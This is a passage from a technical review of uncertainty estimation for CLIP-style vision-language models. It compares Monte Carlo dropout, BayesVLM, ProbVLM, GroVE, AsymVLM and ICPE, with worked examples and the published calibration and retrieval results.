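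Nautiyal and colleagues looked at some images to see what raises the image term and the text term of their score. Sketches, embroideries and toys tended to have a high image term. Some ordinary photographs had a low image term but a high text term. One was a hedge maze that CLIP had labelled "bell cote", a poor fit. CLIP had labelled others with the names of uncommon dog breeds, such as "Walker hound" and "Brittany spaniel". In a random sample of six such photographs, five of the predicted names never appeared in the captions of the reference collection.

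They then counted how often each of 928 predicted ImageNet class names occurred in those captions. Names that occurred more often tended to have a lower average text term, with a Spearman correlation of −0.588. The correlation for the image term was only 0.173. So the text term partly measures how common a name is in a million web captions. CLIP learned from a collection about two thousand times as large and may recognize Brittany spaniels reliably, but a correct label that is rare in the smaller set can still receive a high uncertainty score.

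## The case that ignorance shows as disagreement among plausible versions of the model

Ju and colleagues use density as a stand-in for the total variance of an embedding over the posterior, because calculating that variance for a large encoder requires too much computation. Other researchers approximate the posterior more directly.

Training ends with one setting of the parameters, but many others would have fitted the data about as well. Suppose that one setting recognises cats mainly by their fur and another mainly by their outline. The two settings give a photograph of a cat similar embeddings. A pencil drawing has the outline but not the fur, so they may place it in different regions, and photographs alone can't determine which is right. On the Bayesian view, this disagreement is the model's epistemic uncertainty about the drawing.

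If $N$ versions of an encoder give an image the embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_N$ with mean $\bar z$, the estimate of the total variance is

$$U_{\text{ep}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i - \bar z\rVert^2 = 1 - \lVert \bar z\rVert^2$$

The second form holds because every embedding has length 1. The score is 0 if all versions produce the same embedding and 1 if their embeddings cancel out. Finding the versions is the difficult part.

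### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets random units of a network to zero at each step, so that no single unit becomes indispensable. Engineers normally switch it off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. For an image encoder, the procedure is:

1. Set each unit to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate.
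2. Run the image through the remaining network and record the embedding.
3. Repeat with new random choices until there are $N$ embeddings.
4. Use their total variance as the uncertainty score.

Here are three passes for two invented images with two-dimensional embeddings:

| Image | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Mean | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot, photograph | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.67, 0.73) | 0.018 |
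| Teapot, embroidery | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.87, 0) | 0.249 |

The embroidery's score is 14 times as high. Three passes give only a rough estimate; Ju and colleagues use ten.

It isn't obvious that a network with random units missing is a plausible alternative to the trained one. Gal and Ghahramani argue that it is, provided that the network learned with dropout. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting a column of the next weight matrix to zero, so each pass amounts to drawing the weights $\omega$ from a distribution $q(\omega)$. Training with dropout and weight decay then approximately minimises

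$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\Vert\, p(\omega)\big)$$

The first term is small when the weights predict the training outputs $Y$ well from the inputs $X$. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is small when $q$ stays close to the prior $p(\omega)$. Minimising their sum brings $q$ as close to the posterior as its form allows. This posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model with a distribution over functions. The result requires dropout before every weight layer.

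Gal and Ghahramani tried Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. With dropout switched off after training, the network confidently predicted an absurd value for a date far beyond the data. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still absurd but had a wide margin of uncertainty. The width depended on the network's design. For a network with a different activation function, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the margin visible. Their theory allows for this because the activation function is part of the prior, but the same data can therefore produce very different amounts of uncertainty.

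### What the dropout spread measures

Critics of Monte Carlo dropout object that the spread depends on the chosen dropout rate and need not shrink as data accumulate. A tiny network makes both problems concrete. It has one input $x$, ten hidden units that each copy it, and an output that adds the copies with weights $w_1, \dots, w_{10}$. The training data follow $y = 2x$ exactly. With dropout rate $r$, the variance of the output is

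$$r(1-r)\,x^2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

If training with dropout and no weight decay reaches the minimum loss, all ten weights equal $2/(10(1-r)+r)$. At $x = 1$, the standard deviation of the output is 0.21 for a dropout rate of 10% and 0.57 for a rate of 50%. The standard deviation does not depend on the number of training examples, although a single exact example is enough to determine the slope.

Defenders can answer that the theory doesn't require a fixed rate. Gal and Ghahramani treat the dropout probabilities as parameters of the approximation, so one could fit them along with the weights. In the tiny network, the fitted rate would approach zero as examples accumulated, because only the first term of the objective grows with the data, and the spread would vanish, as it should. But users commonly choose the rate by hand, and Gal and Ghahramani used fixed rates of 10% and 20% in the carbon dioxide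 experiment.

A score used to flag unusual images only has to rank inputs correctly. In the tiny network, changing the rate multiplies the spread at every $x$ by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, but a badly scaled score could still rank its inputs well.

A more basic problem is that the CLIP and SigLIP encoders seem to have been trained without dropout, since their public implementations leave it off by default. Gal and Ghahramani offer Monte Carlo dropout for existing networks "trained with dropout". Anyone who turns dropout on afterwards must choose where to apply it and at what rate, and the argument that training fitted $q$ to the posterior no longer applies.

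If the tiny network is trained without dropout, any ten weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. One network might have ten weights of 0.2, and another might have a single weight of 2 and nine zeros. They compute the same function, but applying dropout at a rate of 10% gives their outputs standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.60 at $x = 1$. The difference reflects only how the weight is distributed across the units. Training with dropout would have ruled out the second network, because dropping its one nonzero weight causes such a large error. In a large encoder trained this way, the spread could still be greater for unfamiliar images, but the theory no longer implies it, so it has to be tested.

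Another drawback is the extra computation. Ju and colleagues put ten passes at 92.5 billion operations per image, compared with 9.25 billion for one. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, but this saves only time. ProbVLM avoids most of the extra computation by applying dropout to a small added network instead of the encoder.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a more literal collection of plausible models. Researchers train the same network several times from different random starting points and measure how much the outputs differ. Mukhoti and colleagues could train five classifiers on CIFAR-10, but five versions of CLIP would require five training runs on 400 million image-caption pairs. Ju and colleagues call ensembles computationally prohibitive for models of this size. Outsiders also lack the training data to build an ensemble of SigLIP models.

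An ensemble of contrastive encoders would also need a different score, one that compares the encoders' cosine similarities or class probabilities instead of their embeddings. Rotating all image and text embeddings together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so two training runs can produce equally good encoders with unrelated coordinates. The variance between their embeddings would then be large even for an ordinary photograph of a cat.

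The same problem affects the definition of epistemic uncertainty as embedding variance. If the posterior covered both encoders and gave every rotated version equal weight, the mean embedding would be zero and every input would have an uncertainty of 1. The definition is useful only if it is restricted to parameter settings near the trained one. Dropout and the Laplace approximation are both restricted in this way.

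### The Laplace approximation in BayesVLM

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters. Its width comes from the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a parameter changes, the data have determined that parameter precisely; if the loss hardly changes, many values remain plausible. For one parameter with loss curvature $h$ and a prior of precision $\lambda$,

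$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{h + \lambda}$$

Computing the standard deviation doesn't require retraining the model. With $\lambda = 1$, a curvature of 99 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of zero gives 1.

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to CLIP and SigLIP in a method called BayesVLM, which treats only the last layer of each encoder as uncertain and keeps the rest fixed. The image encoder's last layer is a matrix $P$ that turns the image features $\phi(x)$ into the embedding $g = P\phi(x)$ before normalisation, and the text encoder's is a similar matrix $Q$.

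Even for these two layers, the full curvature matrix would take up about 1.6 tebibytes. BayesVLM treats the layers as independent and approximates the curvature of each as a Kronecker product of two small matrices. The first, $A$, adds up the products $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the reference images, so it records which feature directions are common. The second, $B$, records how sharply the loss responds to changes in the embedding. After adding the prior to both, the covariance of the image embedding is

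$$\operatorname{Cov}(g) = \big(\phi(x)^\top \tilde A^{-1}\phi(x)\big)\,\tilde B^{-1}$$

Only the number in brackets depends on the image. Suppose there are two features and $\tilde A$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, because the reference images vary mostly along the first feature. The number in brackets is 0.01 for an image with features $(1, 0)$ and 1 for an image with features $(0, 1)$, so the second image has a hundred times the variance.

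This is close to whitened CLIP's density score, although BayesVLM uses the features before the last layer and doesn't subtract their mean. In the argument for REPVLM, scarce data only tends to make parameters uncertain, but here the link follows directly from the formula because the last layer is linear. The formula covers only that layer, so if the frozen layers give a drawing and a photograph the same features, BayesVLM gives them the same uncertainty.

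Treating the two layers as independent is also an approximation, since contrastive training fits images and text together. Baumann and colleagues estimated that the curvature connecting the two layers is about 0.37 times the average curvature within them, which they consider moderate.

### From uncertain embeddings to class probabilities

A classifier needs similarities, so BayesVLM calculates the approximate mean and variance of the cosine without drawing samples. If the image embedding has coordinate means $\mu_{g,i}$ and variances $\sigma^2_{g,i}$, and the text embedding has $\mu_{h,i}$ and $\sigma^2_{h,i}$, then

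$$\mathbb{E}[S] \approx \frac{\sum_i \mu_{g,i}\,\mu_{h,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\mu_{g,i}^2+\sigma_{g,i}^2)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\mu_{h,i}^2+\sigma_{h,i}^2)}}$$

$$\operatorname{Var}[S] \approx \frac{\sum_i \big[\sigma_{g,i}^2(\sigma_{h,i}^2+\mu_{h,i}^2)+\sigma_{h,i}^2\mu_{g,i}^2\big]}{\sum_i (\mu_{g,i}^2+\sigma_{g,i}^2)\,\sum_i (\mu_{h,i}^2+\sigma_{h,i}^2)}$$

For example, suppose an image embedding has mean $(1, 0)$ and a variance of 0.05 in each coordinate, and the text embedding is fixed at $(0.8, 0.6)$. The variance lowers their expected similarity from 0.80 to 0.76, and the similarity has a standard deviation of 0.21.

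Before the softmax, BayesVLM divides each expected similarity by the temperature $\tau$ and by a further factor that grows with the variance:

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}[S]}{\tau^2}}$$

In the earlier example, where the similarities for "cat" and "dog" are 0.05 apart, the ordinary softmax gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. If both similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02, that probability drops to 95.8%. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it drops to 82%. A clear photograph and a smudge can therefore get different probabilities even if the gap between the two similarities is the same for both images.

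All this adds about 0.1% to the computation of a small CLIP model.

### Calibration results

Baumann and colleagues estimated the curvature from 327,680 image-text pairs and then tested whether the class probabilities were calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The comparison includes temperature scaling, which adjusts the softmax temperature once, using labelled ImageNet photographs, and applies it to all inputs. For a small OpenCLIP model, the errors in percentage points were:

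| Test set | Original CLIP | Temperature scaling | BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 6.59 | 5.51 | 4.22 |
| Food-101 | 3.91 | 4.74 | 1.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.31 | 3.07 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.20 | 4.80 | 1.78 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 11.52 | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 8.71 | 2.67 | 2.06 |

BayesVLM has the lowest calibration error of the three on all seven sets, averaging 2.3 points, compared with 3.8 for temperature scaling and 6.2 for the original model. Its accuracy is almost the same as the original's on most of the sets. Temperature scaling achieves more than half of the improvement in calibration, even though it uses the same constant for every image and so can't identify an unfamiliar one. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a score can detect OOD inputs.

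The advantage is smaller with other encoders. With a larger CLIP model, BayesVLM beat temperature scaling on five of the seven datasets. With SigLIP, it improved on the original model's calibration on three datasets and made it worse on four. SigLIP's training data are private, so the curvature was estimated from LAION-400M, a public web collection. That choice of reference data may not explain the weaker results, because replacing LAION-400M with the smaller CC12M collection for CLIP lowered the error on five datasets, though it raised the error on SUN397 from 2.06 to 3.89.

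When Baumann and colleagues heavily blurred the reference images in the proxy dataset, the calibration error on ordinary Food-101 photographs rose from 1.7 to 11.5 points, while accuracy stayed the same. BayesVLM's uncertainty thus depends on the proxy dataset, as a density score does. Its overall scale also depends on a multiplier for the amount of data, which the researchers chose by minimising the prediction loss on 1,097 labelled ImageNet photographs. The width of the posterior is therefore partly a tuned setting, like a dropout rate.

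Baumann and colleagues also tested calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, under covariate shift. On ImageNet-Sketch, the error was 8 points for BayesVLM, 13 for temperature scaling and 16 for the original CLIP. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs with small, off-centre or otherwise difficult objects, it was 23 points for BayesVLM, 18 for temperature scaling and 33 for the original. The 23-point error is hard to reconcile with their claim that BayesVLM "maintains calibration under substantial distribution shift".

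In a demonstration with one clip-art image, more and more of the picture was covered with grey squares, and letters of the caption were replaced with "x". The variance of the image-caption similarity generally rose with the damage. The paper suggests OOD detection as a future use of the method but reports no test of it.

### Choosing what to label next

Active learning uses uncertainty to select the examples a model will learn from. Baumann and colleagues set a target domain, such as clip art, and used each method to select labelled images from a pool of several domains. They then fine-tuned the last layer on the selected images. The domains came from OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in several styles, and from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

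BALD, one of the selection rules, directly measures disagreement. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two plausible versions of a model both give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", they agree that the image is ambiguous, and BALD is zero. If one gives 100% to "cat" and the other 100% to "dog", the average prediction is still 50/50, but BALD is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A second rule, EPIG, estimates how much a new label would reduce uncertainty about the target images.

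BALD and EPIG both outperformed random selection and plain entropy across a range of training-set sizes. A stronger baseline found the target images with the highest entropy and selected their nearest labelled neighbours. It matched BALD and EPIG in accuracy on OfficeHome's product photographs and on ImageNet-Sketch, so much of their gain there may come from steering the selection towards the target domain. EPIG still produced fewer confident mistakes than this baseline, as measured by the log-probability of the correct labels.

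### Is BayesVLM's uncertainty epistemic?

Ju and colleagues class BayesVLM, along with probabilistic embeddings, as a method that measures only aleatoric uncertainty. They leave all such methods out of their experiments because, they say, these provide no principled measure of model confidence.

The classification appears to be a mistake. BayesVLM's output resembles a probabilistic embedding because it gives each input a Gaussian distribution instead of a point, but the spread of that distribution comes from uncertainty about the weights $P$ and $Q$ and shrinks as more data determine them. A caption such as "a pet" would remain ambiguous however precisely the data determined those weights. The variance of an embedding over the posterior is epistemic uncertainty by the definition that Ju and colleagues adopt, and BayesVLM estimates this variance for the last layer of each encoder. A fair objection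 is that the estimate leaves out whatever the earlier layers failed to learn, but that would make it an incomplete measure of epistemic uncertainty rather than a measure of ambiguity.

REPVLM's experiments compare it with Monte Carlo dropout, ProbVLM and four simpler scores, but not with BayesVLM, the method that most directly approximates the posterior in REPVLM's own definition. BayesVLM might have done worse, since good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking of inputs, but without that comparison the experiments can't establish that REPVLM outperforms existing epistemic methods. The comparison would not be hard to run, because BayesVLM adds almost no computation to encoding an image, and Baumann and colleagues have published their code and precomputed curvature estimates.

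## The case for giving each embedding its own spread

BayesVLM gives each input a distribution because the data leave the encoder's weights uncertain. Probabilistic embeddings also replace the single point with a distribution, but they do so because an input may have many correct matches. The caption "a pet" fits thousands of photographs, whose embeddings are scattered over a large region. A wide distribution can cover them, while a narrow one suits a more specific caption such as "a ginger cat asleep in a blue washbasin". On this view, the width of the distribution is the input's uncertainty.

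### What a predicted width measures

In a simple version, a caption has a Gaussian distribution with centre $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Training maximises the likelihood of the embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the images that go with the caption. For one coordinate, this means minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{(z_i-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2\right]$$

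The first term is large if the distribution is too narrow to reach the images, and the second grows with the width. The best variance is the images' mean squared distance from the centre. If half the images lie 0.1 from the centre and half lie 0.3 from it, the variance is 0.05. It would be the same for ten images or ten million with this scatter, so the width represents aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not reduce.

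In practice, most captions come with only one image, so a network predicts the width from the embedding, using what it learned from similar captions. The width then partly reflects the encoder's ignorance as well as the input's ambiguity. If an encoder places sketches far from their captions, and the training pairs include sketches, the network will learn to give sketches wide distributions even when they are unambiguous.

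That only works for kinds of input that occur in the training pairs. For other kinds of input, the network extrapolates, and the loss doesn't prevent it from predicting a narrow distribution. In *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models*, Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler (2025) similarly object to predicting widths with neural networks because these networks tend to be badly calibrated on OOD inputs.

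### Encoders that learn widths during training

PCME (2021), PCME++ (2024) and ProLIP (2025), which all have Sanghyuk Chun as first author, build the distributions into the encoders. In PCME, as Venkataramanan and colleagues describe it, both encoders output the mean and variance of a Gaussian and learn them with a softened contrastive loss. PCME++ saves time by calculating the distance between distributions with a formula. For two independent Gaussians, for example, the expected squared distance is

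$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \sum_j\big(\sigma_{1,j}^2+\sigma_{2,j}^2\big)$$

Two inputs with the same centre are therefore still some distance apart if either is ambiguous.

ProLIP gives each embedding its own spread during pretraining on web-scale data, so it replaces CLIP rather than adding to it. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) measures how well ProLIP's uncertainty separates wrong labels from right ones. On ImageNet-1K, the AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.81 for the temperature-scaled softmax probabilities of a CLIP model. ProLIP also labelled more images correctly (73.7% against 66.7%), so the two scores were tested on different sets of mistakes.

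### ProbVLM

Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues (2023), in *ProbVLM*, leave the encoders frozen and train a small network, or adapter, for each modality. The adapter receives an embedding $z$ and predicts a generalised Gaussian for every coordinate, with centre $\hat z$, scale $\alpha$ and shape $\beta$:

$$p(z) = \frac{\beta}{2\alpha\,\Gamma(1/\beta)}\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{|z-\hat z|}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

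The distribution is an ordinary Gaussian when $\beta = 2$ and a Laplace distribution when $\beta = 1$. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails, so it allows for occasional distant matches.

The loss has two parts. The reconstruction part rewards a high density at the embedding that went in, which keeps $\hat z$ close to the encoder's own answer. The cross-modal part rewards a high density at the embedding of the matching input from the other modality. For an image with centre $\hat z_V$ and a caption with embedding $z_T$, it is

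$$\left(\frac{|\hat z_V - z_T|}{\alpha_V}\right)^{\beta_V} - \log\frac{\beta_V}{\alpha_V} + \log\Gamma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta_V}\right)$$

An adapter could satisfy the reconstruction part by copying its input and shrinking the width towards zero, so information about ambiguity has to come from the cross-modal part. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the uncertainties were meaningful only when this part had some weight, but too much weight could harm the reconstruction.

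The aleatoric variance follows from the predicted scale and shape:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \alpha^2\,\frac{\Gamma(3/\beta)}{\Gamma(1/\beta)}$$

For $\beta = 2$, the variance equals $\alpha^2/2$. Some of this variance is unrelated to ambiguity, because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere and every distribution must be wide enough to span the gap between them.

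To estimate epistemic uncertainty, ProbVLM applies Monte Carlo dropout to the adapter at a rate of 10% and takes the variance of the predicted centres. It adds this to the aleatoric variance to get the total uncertainty. The adapter was trained with dropout, unlike the CLIP encoders, so the Bayesian argument for the method applies better to it. But the dropout variance reflects uncertainty only about the adapter's parameters, because the encoder's stay fixed. If CLIP wrongly places a sketch of a violin among ordinary photographs of guitars, the adapter receives a vector similar to those it was trained on, and its dropout variance can be low.

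### A wide distribution with little dropout variance

Here are invented values of one coordinate for two captions, with $\beta = 2$. The second caption describes, in heraldic language, a silver unicorn rearing on a blue shield.

| Caption | Scale $\alpha$ | Centre in five dropout passes | Aleatoric variance | Dropout variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a pet" | 0.4 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.00004 | 0.08004 |
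| "azure, a unicorn rampant argent" | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

The aleatoric variance of 0.08 means that matches for a vague caption like "a pet" typically lie about 0.28 from the centre. The tiny dropout variance means that the adapter predicts almost the same centre whichever units are dropped. The caption is therefore familiar, and more training pairs would probably change little.

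The heraldic caption describes one specific design, so its distribution is narrow. The adapter was trained on few captions like it, so the distribution's centre moves a lot from pass to pass. Neither the width nor this movement measures whether CLIP's text encoder encoded the heraldry correctly.

The total is three times as high for "a pet" as for the unicorn. Because ambiguity can dominate the total, the dropout variance alone is a better score for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

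### ProbVLM's own tests

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ProbVLM mainly on retrieval, which means finding the caption for an image or the image for a caption. They grouped the queries by uncertainty and measured each group's Recall@1, the share of queries for which a correct match ranks first. Recall should fall from each group to the next as uncertainty rises, so the Spearman correlation between the two should be −1.

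With CLIP and an adapter trained on MS-COCO, the correlation between uncertainty and recall was −0.99 for finding the captions of MS-COCO images. It was only −0.30 for finding the images from the captions, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that recall "consistently drops" as uncertainty rises. In another test, mean uncertainty rose steadily as they masked more of the images and texts. Masking removes information, so aleatoric uncertainty alone would explain this rise.

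Their model-selection test comes closest to testing unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each of several collections, then measured each copy's mean uncertainty on a collection it had not been tuned on. On MS-COCO's everyday photographs, the copy tuned on the similar Flickr30k collection had a mean uncertainty of 7.3 and a Recall@1 of 58.1%, compared with 15.4 and 8.8% for the copy tuned on birds. Choosing the copy with the lowest uncertainty gave the best model for three of the four collections and the second best for the fourth.

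ProbVLM's uncertainty can indicate that a model is poorly suited to a whole dataset. The ProbVLM paper does not test the harder task of picking out one unfamiliar image from a mixed set, and it does not report how the dropout variance performs by itself.

### GroVE and AsymVLM

GroVE, the method of Venkataramanan and colleagues, replaces the adapter's neural networks with Gaussian processes. In a Gaussian process, nearby inputs have similar outputs, and predictions become less certain further from the data. GroVE works as follows:

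1. Assign each image-caption pair a single point in a small latent space, with 5 or 10 dimensions.
2. Fit one Gaussian process that predicts the image embedding from this point, and another that predicts the text embedding.
3. Adjust the points and the processes so that they reconstruct both embeddings and the two predicted distributions match.
4. For a new embedding, search for the latent point that explains it best, starting from a random position. The uncertainty is the predicted variance there, averaged over the embedding's coordinates.

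To save computation, 250 "inducing points" stand in for the full set of latent points. With a single inducing point of variance $s$, the predicted variance at a distance $r$ from it is

$$1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}(1-s)$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. For $s = 0.1$, the variance is 0.10 at the inducing point, 0.67 at a distance of $\ell$ and almost exactly 1 at $3\ell$.

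Venkataramanan and colleagues present GroVE as a way to model ambiguity, and Nautiyal and colleagues list it as purely aleatoric, although variance that rises away from the data looks epistemic. Distance in the latent space also differs from distance between embeddings. Because GroVE searches for the best explanation available in a few dimensions, it may choose a familiar latent point for an unfamiliar image.

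AsymVLM gives a distribution only to text. Ju, Andersson and colleagues, who present it in *Exploiting the Asymmetric Uncertainty Structure of Pre-trained VLMs on the Unit Hypersphere* (2025), reason that a caption can describe many images while an image shows one particular scene. Each caption gets a distribution on the sphere, such as the von Mises–Fisher distribution, with a mean direction $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$:

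$$p(z) \propto e^{\kappa\langle\mu, z\rangle}$$

A high $\kappa$ makes the distribution narrow. If two images have cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 to the caption's mean direction, the first has 148 times the density of the second when $\kappa = 100$, but only 2.7 times when $\kappa = 20$. A vague caption should therefore have a low $\kappa$, so that it does not strongly favour one image.

This design fits the geometry of the embeddings, unlike ProbVLM and GroVE, which use distributions in flat space. But AsymVLM still represents each image as a single point, so it gives no uncertainty score for an unfamiliar photograph. The AsymVLM paper lists this as a limitation and suggests data augmentation as a possible way to add such a score.

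### Do the widths track ambiguity?

Nautiyal and colleagues compared these adapters with GeoFlowVLM's aleatoric score, which measures how much a caption narrows down the possible images:

$$U_{\text{aleatoric}}(t) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid t)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the caption rules nothing out. In a collection of four equally common images, a caption that fits all four has a score of 0, one that fits two has −0.69, and one that fits a single image has −1.39. Unlike a single predicted width, this score can handle a caption whose matches form several separate clusters.

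Every method was trained on the same million captioned web images, then tested with CLIP and SigLIP on four datasets, in both directions of retrieval. GeoFlowVLM's score correlated negatively with Recall@1 in all 16 settings. ProbVLM's correlation was positive in two settings, and two versions of AsymVLM each had a positive correlation in one. GroVE showed no consistent trend.

GeoFlowVLM's advantage was clearest on birds and flowers, where a query has many correct matches. On Flickr30k and MS-COCO, ProbVLM and AsymVLM did better in most settings. AsymVLM's correlations for finding images from captions on those two datasets were between −0.94 and −1.00, so a single width can evidently track ambiguity well, at least for everyday captions. Four of AsymVLM's seven authors also wrote *GeoFlowVLM*, so the comparison is not neutral.

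The methods look less reliable when the results of different teams stand side by side. These are the Spearman correlations for CLIP on MS-COCO:

| Tested by | Method | Finding captions for images | Finding images for captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay and colleagues | ProbVLM | −0.99 | −0.30 |
| Venkataramanan and colleagues | ProbVLM | −0.72 | 0.09 |
| Venkataramanan and colleagues | GroVE | −0.90 | −0.81 |
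| Nautiyal and colleagues | ProbVLM | −0.93 | −0.98 (score inverted) |
| Nautiyal and colleagues | GroVE | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nautiyal and colleagues | GeoFlowVLM | −0.91 | −0.98 |

GroVE did well in the paper that introduced it but failed in the later comparison, which used a larger encoder and different training data. Either difference could explain the failure, but a score that depends so heavily on the set-up is risky to use on new data.

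ProbVLM's −0.98 calls for even more caution. For text queries, Nautiyal and colleagues ranked captions by the inverse of the predicted variance to match the order used by the other methods. CLIP therefore erred most often on the captions with the narrowest distributions, whereas the theory predicts the most errors on those with the widest.

The comparison also did not test image widths, because when the query was an image, every method used the uncertainty of the caption that CLIP retrieved for it. The results support predicted widths as a measure of ambiguity in text, but most OOD detection concerns images.

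### ICPE: one distribution per class

The method of Lin and colleagues, ICPE, gives a distribution to each class instead of each input. It requires labelled images but no training of a network:

1. Run the labelled images through the frozen image encoder.
2. Reduce the embeddings to the 128 directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the images of each class.
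4. Let CLIP label a new image as usual.
5. Compute the image's log-density under every class's Gaussian, apply a softmax across the classes, and take the value $s_d$ for the class that CLIP chose.
6. Combine it with CLIP's own highest softmax probability:

$$U_{\text{ICPE}} = 1 - \frac{p_{\max} + s_d}{2}$$

Suppose CLIP labels an Eskimo dog a Siberian husky with a probability of 0.90, but the Gaussians give the highest probability to "Eskimo dog" and only 0.05 to "Siberian husky". The uncertainty is 0.525. If the Gaussians had also given "Siberian husky" 0.90, the uncertainty would have been 0.10.

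Reducing the embedding to 128 directions matters because a class may have fewer images than the embedding has coordinates, which makes a full Gaussian unstable. The reduction raised the AUROC of the density part from 0.85 to 0.93 on Food-101 but lowered it slightly on flowers and textures.

Lin and colleagues measured how well each score separated CLIP's wrong labels from its right ones. For a small CLIP model, the AUROCs were:

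| Test set | Softmax probability | BayesVLM | ProbVLM | ICPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Food-101 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| EuroSAT | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

ProbVLM was close to chance or worse. BayesVLM, despite its good calibration, ranked mistakes no better than the ordinary softmax probability.

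ICPE leads by a wide margin, but it used labelled images from each test set's training split, and the other three scores in the table did not. Its Gaussians are effectively a second classifier, so high uncertainty often means that this classifier and CLIP predict different labels. On EuroSAT, CLIP labels only 36% of the images correctly, and a classifier fitted to labelled satellite images can easily detect CLIP's mistakes. In that situation, a user might do better to adopt the second classifier's predictions than to use them only as a warning.

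On ImageNet-1K, ICPE beat the other methods with only 10 labelled images per class, though that is still 10,000 images in total. With fewer than about 400 images per class, a simpler version that ignores correlations between directions worked better than full Gaussians.

To test ICPE under covariate shift, Lin and colleagues fitted it to ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to three variants. The AUROCs for a CLIP model with finer image patches were:

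| Test set | Temperature-scaled softmax | ICPE, full Gaussians | ICPE, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-C (artificially corrupted images) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-A (naturally difficult photographs) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The advantage shrinks on the corrupted images and reverses on the difficult photographs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the failure on ImageNet-A, and they did not test renditions or sketches. Their claim of robustness to distribution shift therefore holds only for mild shifts.

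The softmax in step 5 suggests another weakness in ICPE, because it discards the overall size of the densities, which indicates whether an image is unfamiliar. If an image's log-density is −100 for "husky" and −110 for the next class, $s_d$ is 0.99995. A second image with values of −1,000 and −1,010 gets exactly the same $s_d$, although it is far from both classes. DDU also fits one Gaussian per class, but it adds up the densities without normalising them, so it would give the second image a much higher uncertainty.

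Lin and colleagues themselves conclude from examples that ICPE mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, such as when a photograph shows both a cowboy boot and a cowboy hat. They also found some signs that it reacts to unusual images. For example, it gave an atypical wooden spoon a high uncertainty even though CLIP had labelled it correctly.

### Which of these methods are OOD detectors?

ProbVLM, GroVE, AsymVLM and ICPE were not proposed as OOD detectors. Upadhyay and colleagues proposed ProbVLM for retrieval, active learning and model selection. GroVE was applied to retrieval, active learning and answering questions about images, AsymVLM mainly to retrieval, and ICPE to finding classification errors. Lin and colleagues describe PCME++ and ProLIP as designed to improve accuracy or calibration.

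Later work nevertheless uses ProbVLM as a baseline for OOD detection, because it is the only one of these adapters with a separate epistemic score. Nautiyal and colleagues use the variance of its predicted centres over 15 dropout passes and ignore the predicted widths. A poor result in such a test is evidence against dropout in a small adapter, but provides little evidence about how well probabilistic embeddings measure ambiguity.

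## The case that out of distribution depends on the labels in use

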